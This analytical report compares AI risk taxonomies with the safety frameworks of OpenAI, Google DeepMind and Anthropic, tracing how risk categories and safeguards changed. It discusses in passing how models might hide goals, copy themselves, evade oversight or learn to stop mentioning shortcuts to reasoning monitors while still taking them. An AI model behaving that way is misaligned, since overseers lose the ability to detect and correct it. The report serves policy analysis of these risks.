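Many of the documents also have no legal force. According to the newsletter summary, most of the archive consists of laws and proposed laws, of which 44% are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. The defunct group presumably includes many bills that never passed. The mapping is therefore better evidence of what American lawmakers have considered than of what companies must do.

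#### Outside the United States

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the European Union. They read individual provisions rather than whole documents. When they searched for a type of provision and confirmed there was none, they recorded the absence, so readers can tell a real gap from a missing record.

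Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or systems, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The prohibitions also suit some risks better than others. They concern what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on conduct could apply to a general who uses AI to seize power, although it might be hard to enforce once he had succeeded. It does much less about a misaligned system that causes harm without being told to. Schwab and colleagues did not sort provisions by the MIT repository's categories, so this difference in coverage is inferred from the form of the rules, not measured.

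Even an enforceable rule may not work. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post that scores policies risk by risk, gives its top score to policies that attempt enforceable provisions, whether or not those provisions work. No voluntary framework earned that score for any risk. The post also argues that companies have little reason to write binding rules about their own market concentration. This is another possible reason for a gap in coverage, unrelated to how risks are labeled.

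### A list of 831 safeguards

An organisation that has identified a risk still has to find a mitigation for it. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The sources include US and UK government guidance, the third draft of the EU Code, and a safety index from the Future of Life Institute. The researchers sorted the mitigations into four categories with 23 subcategories:

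- **Governance and oversight:** 248 mitigations, such as risk committees and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Technical and security:** 101 mitigations, such as alignment methods and protection against theft of a model.
- **Operational processes:** 295 mitigations, such as testing, monitoring and staged release.
- **Transparency and accountability:** 171 mitigations, such as incident reports and access for outside researchers.

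The other 16 fitted none of these. Some describe broad conditions, such as a "safety culture", that are hard to turn into a single action.

The researchers considered sorting the mitigations by the risk each one addresses. They instead sorted them by stage of an AI system's life and by whether they are technical or human measures, because this fitted the largest share of the mitigations. This is practical because a measure such as independent testing can help with many risks, and sorting by risk would list it many times. But the list has no heading for power concentration, so a manager worried about that risk can't find the relevant measures in one place.

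Seven of the 13 source documents explicitly link mitigations to risks, and they supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations (65%). The database has fields for an identifier, a name and a description, but the paper mentions no field for the risk. Readers who want the links must look for them in the descriptions or the source documents. Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step. In April 2026, Michaels and colleagues were still exploring how to connect the two taxonomies.

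#### Alignment, control and internal oversight

The table shows the subcategories that matter most for the risks at issue. The last column is a judgement about where each would help and is not part of the database.

| Subcategory | Mitigations | Source documents, out of 13 | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 | Potentially all the risks |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 | Potentially all the risks |
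| Board structure and oversight | 35 | 8 | Failures of internal oversight; misuse of a model by one leader |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 | Theft of a model; tampering by insiders |
| Access management | 23 | 7 | Misuse by customers |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 | Secret plans inside a company |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 | Misalignment |
| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 3 | Leaders who put profit or power before safety |

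Only nine mitigations, about 1%, are classed as alignment methods. Internal oversight accounts for 53, still only about 6%, counting the subcategories for boards, whistleblowers and conflicts of interest together.

No subcategory in the database is devoted to limiting who controls a model. Access management comes closest by name, but it concerns who may use an AI system and for what purpose. Checking customers' identities would not stop an executive from giving the company's own model secret instructions. A rule that several people must authorise a major decision might, but the researchers list such rules under board oversight, so a reader has to know to look there.

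These counts are weak evidence of how well protected anyone is. Two documents, from NIST and the UK government, supplied 373 of the mitigations, so the totals depend heavily on how a few long documents divide the subject, as they do for the repository's entries on governance failure. Tests for hidden goals could also be listed under testing rather than alignment. Saeri and colleagues caution that a rarely mentioned mitigation may still be important or widely used.

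#### What "risk management" means

"Risk management" accounts for 15% of the mitigations and appears in all 13 documents, but its definition varies. Most definitions include identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. Some also include the rules and culture that connect those activities, while others emphasise monitoring a system after release. In an earlier survey that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management", more than for any other practice.

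The term "risk management" is so broad that it can be used without describing what anyone will do about a specific risk. Two companies could both report using risk management against misalignment, even if one trains its models differently and the other holds a quarterly meeting. The term also contributed to errors by the language model that scored the laws.

### What people did after real incidents

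The mitigation list describes what organisations should do. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compares it with what people reportedly did after AI systems failed. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases, with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted the responses, and the researchers classified 6,893 of the entries.

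Many responses did not fit MIT's four categories, so four more were added: corrective and restrictive actions; legal, regulatory and enforcement actions; financial, economic and market controls; and avoidance and denial. This raised the number of subcategories from 23 to 32. The new subcategories account for 37% of the labels in two of the databases and 42% in the third. At least one appears in more than three-quarters of the classified entries.

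The additions matter for power concentration because many of them describe action from outside the organisation that caused the problem. A court or regulator can act against a company whose own leaders are the danger, while its internal risk committee may not be able to. A manager who chose safeguards only from MIT's original list would see fewer of these options, though that list was never meant to record punishments.

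"Avoidance and denial" needs its own category because a company that denies responsibility has responded to an incident without reducing any risk. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need. If denials and repairs shared a general label such as "company response", a company that only denied responsibility could look as active as one that fixed the fault.

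The shares probably overstate how common lawsuits and public denials are, because journalists can report a court case more easily than a quiet change to a training method. The researchers did not check whether companies carried out the responses they announced or whether those responses worked.

### From a catalogue to a checklist

Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, has built a framework using MIT's categories. The framework connects more than 80 risk scenarios with more than 100 controls and over 100 regulations, according to a testimonial from Ian Eisenberg, the company's head of AI, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. Credo AI used MIT's repository as a starting point for its list of risks and MIT's mitigation taxonomy to organise its controls.

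Credo AI reduced the repository's roughly 1,600 entries to about 80 scenarios, or about 20 entries per scenario if the scenarios represent every entry. The distinctions at issue could survive this reduction, because 80 scenarios are more than enough to give each of the 24 subdomains at least one. Credo AI's totals don't show whether it kept the repository's proportions, which would mean about six scenarios on misalignment, three on power centralization and three on governance failure.

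In one example, misalignment kept its separate name in a list of controls and led to a safeguard specific to it. The *Unified Control Framework* (2025), which Eisenberg also co-wrote, is one of the 13 sources in the mitigation scan. Saeri and colleagues quote its control "implement AI alignment validation system", which the framework connects to the risk of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That is the repository's own label for misalignment. The example doesn't show whether any company has put the control into practice.

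Software can also combine catalogues without merging their categories. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source toolkit that includes IBM's risk atlas, the MIT repository, material from NIST, and links between them. IBM's atlas has no entries under misalignment, so a company that uses it would have to follow those links to another catalogue to find any.

#### What a crosswalk can show

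A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one catalogue with those of others. In a crosswalk from the AI auditing company Eticas, Galdon Clavell and colleagues divide AI risks into 10 categories and 70 subcategories and map them to 18 external frameworks. The 10 categories include "Governance", "Organisational Readiness", "Agentic AI" and "Autonomy and Agency". None is named after misalignment, loss of control or power concentration, but that alone doesn't show that Eticas merged these risks into governance. These risks could have their own subcategories or be outside the scope of the company's audits.

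The most useful part of Eticas's design is the level below its categories, where it divides each risk into mechanisms, the different ways the risk can come about, and attaches tests to them. It lists three mechanisms for leaks of personal data. A model can reveal data that somebody entered during use, repeat data from its training, or pass one customer's data to another. Eticas has tests for two of these and lists the third without one, so an auditor can see what is missing.

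The worked example uses published results for an old version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when it was shown no examples of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The average is 45%, but Eticas grades a model by its worst result and gave this one an E, the lowest grade. Eticas also sets a stricter limit for leaks of training data, because people may not know that their data was in the training set. The most severe rating starts at a 30% leak rate for training data, compared with 60% for data entered during use. A single average for "privacy" would hide both the worst result and the difference between these two kinds of leak.

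The same structure could work for a register of catastrophic risks. It might list loss of control once, with separate tests for a model that hides its goals, a model that copies itself and an operator who cannot switch the model off. An empty line would show that nobody had tested for one of these, even if the category as a whole looked well covered.

A crosswalk can show that a category in one catalogue has no match in another, but explaining the gap takes more work. For instance, European data protection law plainly protects personal data, but Eticas does not map it directly. Its crosswalk links to that law only through a separate vocabulary of privacy terms. Timing can also create gaps; for example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues observe that the main AI regulations predate the widespread use of AI agents. Some risks may also be outside a catalogue's scope, as with IBM's atlas.

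A researcher would have to rule out these other explanations before attributing a missing safeguard to the labels. The best evidence would come from an organisation that changed its safeguards after changing its risk categories, while its products and legal duties stayed much the same.

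## Whether company safeguards change when risk categories change

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish policies that link named risks to safeguards, and all three have revised them. These revisions come closest to the missing test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the parts they share. A company sets capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would make it dangerous without further protection. It then promises security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and limits on how people can use the model.

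OpenAI promised less about several risks when it moved them out of its main categories, but Google DeepMind promised more about misalignment when it merged that risk with another. Some of the largest changes in safeguards came without any change of category.

### OpenAI on persuasion and autonomy

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version from December 2023, tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate models in each category before and after adding mitigations. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, so the same limit applied to all four categories.

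The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises safeguards when a model reaches the "high" or "critical" threshold in one of them. The company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports. The framework also adds "research" categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests but sets no thresholds.

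| Risk | Beta version, 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | What OpenAI promised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Rules for how models behave, limits on political use, investigations of misuse |
| Self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | Safeguards at the high and critical thresholds |
| Working alone for long periods; copying itself | Part of model autonomy | Research categories | Threat models and tests |
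| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked with chemical and biological weapons | Research category | Threat models and tests |
| Hiding abilities; undermining safeguards | No category of their own | Research categories | Threat models and tests |

OpenAI moved its safeguards against persuasion to other policies. It now relies on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. None of these commits the company to measure how persuasive a model is and withhold it if it is too persuasive. The investigations start only once people are using the model, and closing an account can't undo an influence campaign that has already worked.

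Autonomy is closer to loss of control. Under the beta version, a high rating for autonomy would have blocked a release. Version 2 has no threshold for a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, though a model that became very good at this might reach the threshold for cybersecurity or self-improvement. But version 2 also made the risk easier to see by naming it separately. Fortune reports that some experts praised OpenAI for clearer categories and for emphasising self-replication and the evasion of safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. Splitting a category can therefore make a risk more visible while weakening the company's commitment to act on it.

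OpenAI's reason was that the research categories could pose severe risks but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The blogger thezvi objects to those criteria in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. They require, among other things, a plausible, measurable and severe threat model, so the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. The drafters of the EU's code of practice used similar criteria, which would be hard for power concentration to meet.

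Nuclear and radiological weapons allow a cleaner comparison because they started in the same category as biological and chemical weapons. After OpenAI split the category, it kept tracking only biological and chemical risks, and only those had thresholds and safeguards. This doesn't prove that the new category caused the difference, because OpenAI may have judged that its models added less to nuclear risk and chosen both the category and the weaker commitment for that reason.

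The framework also puts its safeguards against misalignment under cybersecurity, where few readers would look for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of version 2, points out that no other category triggers them. This makes some sense, because a misaligned model with strong hacking skills could do far more damage than one without them. But a manager who copied OpenAI's categories into a risk register would have no entry for misalignment, and could leave out safeguards that OpenAI promises.

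### How Google DeepMind moved misalignment

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, each built around "critical capability levels", its name for thresholds of severe harm. Version 1.0, from May 2024, had an autonomy category. A model met the threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company defined autonomy only as a misuse risk and left misaligned AI to future work.

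In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped autonomy as a risk category and added "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. According to a footnote, the new section covered most of the advanced risk from autonomy. Google DeepMind had thought that autonomy needed only moderate security and no extra limits on deployment when it was classed as a misuse risk. Once it was classed as a misalignment risk, the company called for someone to monitor what the model was planning. Google DeepMind therefore suggested different safeguards for the same ability, depending on whether a person or the model might misuse it.

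| Version | Category | Safeguard | How firm it was | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | None for misalignment | None specific to it | Left to future work | Might need new tests and controls |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment | Software that monitors the model's written reasoning | An initial approach | The field should prepare, though nobody knows how likely the risk is |
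| 3.0, September 2025 | Misalignment | The same monitoring, for high-stakes internal use | "Illustrative only" | The approach was too new |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Machine-learning R&D and misalignment | Regular assessments of the remaining risk, with monitoring or other safeguards if it is too high | A condition for external release and high-risk internal use | None given for the merger |

*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives Google DeepMind's reason for version 2.0. In that version, the company called monitoring an effective mitigation for models that reached the lower of two thresholds. It also recommended that developers write a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low, and test it by assuming that the model is trying to undermine control.

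In version 3.0 (2025), monitoring became "one possible mitigation". Google DeepMind gave no criteria for deciding whether a misalignment risk was acceptable and left misalignment out of its list of identified risk domains. A reader who compared only the two misalignment sections would conclude that the company had weakened its safeguards.

However, part of the protection against misalignment had moved to the category for AI research, where a stronger safeguard had appeared. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that models able to speed up AI research pose misalignment risks as well as misuse risks, partly because developers are likely to build them into the development process. The company therefore extended its safety-case reviews, previously required only before general release, to large-scale internal use of such models.

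#### The merger in 2026

Version 3.1 (2026) then merged the two categories. It kept the lower misalignment threshold almost word for word, but renamed it "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company must now regularly assess the remaining risk from such a model, including the risk from its use inside Google. Version 3.0 did not explicitly require this.

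*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests that the company merged the categories because the risks have similar threat models and need similar mitigations. This is plausible, but it is the researcher's presumption, not Google DeepMind's explanation. The researcher welcomes the earlier threshold but criticises its vague definition, because nobody outside the company can tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

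The merger also removed a second, higher misalignment threshold, which versions 2.0 and 3.0 had for models that could undermine control even while software monitored their reasoning. Version 3.1 doesn't include the deletion in its list of changes. The company no longer has a named point at which it would have to admit that monitoring had stopped working. No existing safeguard was lost, because the earlier versions listed only "future work" for that threshold.

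The remaining threshold also has a lower rank. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and stealth is one of them. Only critical levels require a safety case, and the critical levels in the merged category concern how far a model speeds up or automates AI research. A model that could hide from every monitor but was mediocre at research would therefore reach the tracked level but not a critical one. Such a model may never exist, because the two abilities will probably improve together, but separate categories would have made this gap easier to notice.

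Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. If its tests miss those propensities, the company could therefore see no reason for any other safeguard.

### Opposite decisions about manipulation

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own. The new threshold covers a model that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, when this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Flynn and colleagues say the category puts the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice.

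| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dropped | Added |
| Test against a threshold before release | No longer part of the framework | Yes |
| Condition for releasing a model above the threshold | None in the framework | An approved safety case |
| Security for the model's weights | Not tied to this risk | A recommended level |
| Action against misuse | Limits on political use; investigations | Monitoring, account moderation and similar measures |

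This is the best available comparison between a company that has a risk category and one that doesn't. Both companies watch for people who misuse their products, so much of their day-to-day work looks alike. They differ in their tests and approvals before release. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation, some of which use human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The category therefore came with substantial testing work.

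The comparison involves only two companies, though, and they differ in many other ways. Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

New law is another possible explanation. The final EU Code came out two months before version 3.0 and also uses the name "harmful manipulation". Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations", which closely follows the Code's definition of loss of control. The timing and wording make it likely that the Code influenced both categories, though nobody at the company appears to have confirmed this.

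### Anthropic's change of structure

Anthropic's revisions show that a company can change its safety policy substantially without merging any risks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds and matched them to standards of protection called AI Safety Levels.

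One earlier revision, version 2.1 in March 2025, did split a category by dividing the threshold for automated AI research in two. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can fully replace an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic required stronger security for the higher threshold, so the finer labels led to different safeguards, as a split should in theory.

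Version 3.0 (2026) then restructured the whole policy. Its main parts are recommendations for the AI industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with rules for external review. Notes on the AI Safety Levels moved to an appendix, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, kept the same main headings.

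GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the roadmap and risk reports but says they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. It raises the concern that other companies could use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Even so, it considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

Clearer wording can matter as much as a new category. In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic stated more plainly that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it. This freedom applies to every risk, but the wording does not commit the company to pausing.

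### Whether anyone names power concentration

Power concentration is not a category in the second version of OpenAI's safety framework or in any of the four versions of Google DeepMind's. Both companies define their categories by what a model can do, but the danger in a coup comes mostly from who directs the model. Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" that automated AI research could increase, but it doesn't define the term or set out a specific safeguard for those risks. Anthropic has organized its policy by procedure since version 3.0, with no main heading for any single risk.

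Some existing safeguards would still help. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raised the recommended security for its misuse thresholds to a new standard, "Security Level 2+". The company's examples of extra measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. Such a review might catch someone secretly training a model to obey him. Anthropic expanded its reporting and anti-retaliation policy in early 2026, and that policy could help an employee who noticed such a plan, at least if the plan broke the company's safety policy.

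These measures guard against rogue staff much better than they guard against the company itself harming the public. The new standard covers *unauthorised* changes to a model, so a chief executive could avoid it by authorising the change. Google DeepMind also writes that its baseline controls already deal with insiders who misuse a model's dangerous capabilities, and that no further controls are needed for now. That judgement covers the misuse risks in its framework, which are weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Because the framework has no category for power concentration, nobody has to check whether the same controls would stop a senior leader from seizing power.

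### An evaluation of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from the standards of older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it adopted every best practice found among the twelve.

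| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Risk identification had the lowest median of the four parts. It covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and models how each risk could lead to harm. Most companies scored near zero on finding unknown risks because they begin with a fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and have no process for noticing what the list leaves out. Such a company is unlikely to notice on its own that its list has no category for power concentration.

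The framework from NAVER, a South Korean technology company, comes closest to using the kind of broad label at issue, because it treats loss of control as one undivided category. That category would include a model that hides its goals, a model that copies itself and a society that slowly becomes dependent on AI, although these need different safeguards.

Companies can't adopt safeguards that haven't been invented, even if they divide risks into finer categories. Stelling and colleagues found that mitigations for loss of control were vastly underdeveloped across the industry. Companies typically describe open research questions instead of measures they will take. Google DeepMind divided misalignment into two thresholds in 2025 and still had no mitigation for the higher one.

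The scores are limited evidence about safety. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether the documents contained a commitment, not how good it was, and warn that companies may not follow their written commitments. The evaluation also predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

### Separating labels from other causes

If labels drove safeguards, the two should usually change together, and safeguards should seldom change by themselves. The table sets out the main cases.

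| Case | What happened to the category | What happened to the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, persuasion (2025) | Dropped | Moved to other policies, without the limit on release |
| OpenAI, nuclear and radiological weapons (2025) | Split off and demoted | Thresholds removed |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment (2025) | Renamed | Weaker in its own section, stronger under AI research |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment (2026) | Merged | Regular risk assessment required |
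| Google DeepMind, automated AI research (2025–26) | Moved out of misuse, then merged with misalignment | Recommended security levels unchanged |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks (2026) | Unchanged | Recommended security raised |
| Anthropic, the whole policy (2026) | Replaced as the main structure | Commitments reorganised around reports and a roadmap |

Automated AI research is the clearest case of a risk that changed category while its recommended safeguards stayed the same. Google DeepMind put it under misuse in version 2.0, gave it a separate category in version 3.0 and combined it with misalignment in version 3.1. Throughout, the recommended security was level 3 for models that greatly accelerate research and level 4 for models that automate it. These levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND and depend on how damaging it would be if someone stole the model, which is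 the same whatever category the risk is in.

Cyberattacks are the reverse case. The heading and the threshold stayed the same in 2026, but Google DeepMind raised the recommended security.

Even where a risk's category and safeguards both changed, the new category may not have caused the change in safeguards. The same people usually revise both in the same document, and they may decide on the safeguards first. OpenAI, for example, uses "research category" for risks it does not yet consider ready for tracking, so the label reflects a decision to promise less. Google DeepMind similarly gave misalignment no criteria for acceptable risk in version 3.0 because it considered its approach exploratory.

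A label could still have effects later. Staff who join after a revision may take the categories as given, and budgets may follow those categories, as in the allocation experiments. The published frameworks can't show whether this happens, because they don't include budgets or staff numbers.

#### Stronger models

OpenAI's recent history supports a different explanation, that companies add safeguards when their models become more dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already running new monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead, while it was still rewriting the categories.

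On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The resulting safeguards OpenAI describes cover alignment and monitoring as well as abuse by hackers. A cybersecurity label therefore led to safeguards against misalignment, as the analysis of version 2 had predicted.

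Stronger models can't explain everything. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both improving their models in 2025 when they made opposite decisions about manipulation.

#### Competition and law

Competition can lead a company to weaken its safeguards even when the risk category stays the same. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker mitigations. If they do, releasing its own model adds less risk, so the model may need fewer safeguards. This reasoning is correct for a single release, but Stelling and colleagues point out that if several companies measure risk against their competitors, they could all lower their standards together.

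Google DeepMind's promise to stop work also became less explicit, for every risk category at once and without any categories having to be merged. Version 1.0 committed the company to put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols, if a model reached a test threshold before the mitigations were ready. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 instead set conditions under which the company will consider the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found a similar weakening of commitments elsewhere and warn that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

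The EU Code requires signatories to assess specified risks, which encourages companies to add categories. California's SB-53, however, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less or make vaguer promises. A company could do this by moving a risk from a category with firm thresholds to an exploratory one.

Companies can also keep their legal commitments in a separate document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, but its approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI follows the Code in full, it has to assess harmful manipulation even though it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. Anyone who judged its safeguards from only one of these documents would miss this.

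### What companies report having done

Reports on individual models give some evidence of how companies applied their risk categories. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro followed version 3.0 of its framework. In the report, the company listed four risk domains and described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so misalignment kept the weaker status it had in the framework.

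But the company's researchers had already built tests for the risk. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests of whether a model can work out its situation and reason its way around oversight. A model that fails them is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully, and the researchers used this to argue that the Gemini models of the time were safe. The tests came out in 2025, before version 3.1 used the same two terms for its threshold.

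After Google merged the risks in its framework, its staff still distinguished between them. The "Loss of Control" chapter of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate assessments of automated AI research, loss of control and alignment. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

The report includes a subsection on independent external testing for each of the three misuse risks, but not for AI research or loss of control. Outside testers may have contributed to those two assessments in other ways. If they did not, the risks in the merged category received less outside scrutiny than the misuse risks.

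A safeguard can also become less effective even if the risk category, the threshold and the safeguard the company promised all stay the same on paper. Suppose that during training a company penalised a model for taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and software that monitors written reasoning would then catch fewer shortcuts.

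Google also limited who could use Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricted access reduces the chance of misuse by strangers but does little about misalignment during internal use, and it leaves a very capable model in fewer hands.

OpenAI has since described safeguards that work the same way whether it classes a danger as cybersecurity, autonomy or misalignment. On 18 November 2026, it set out measures for three stages: research, internal use and external use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving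 the order. These measures would not help against a leader who controls both the model and the people who can give that order.
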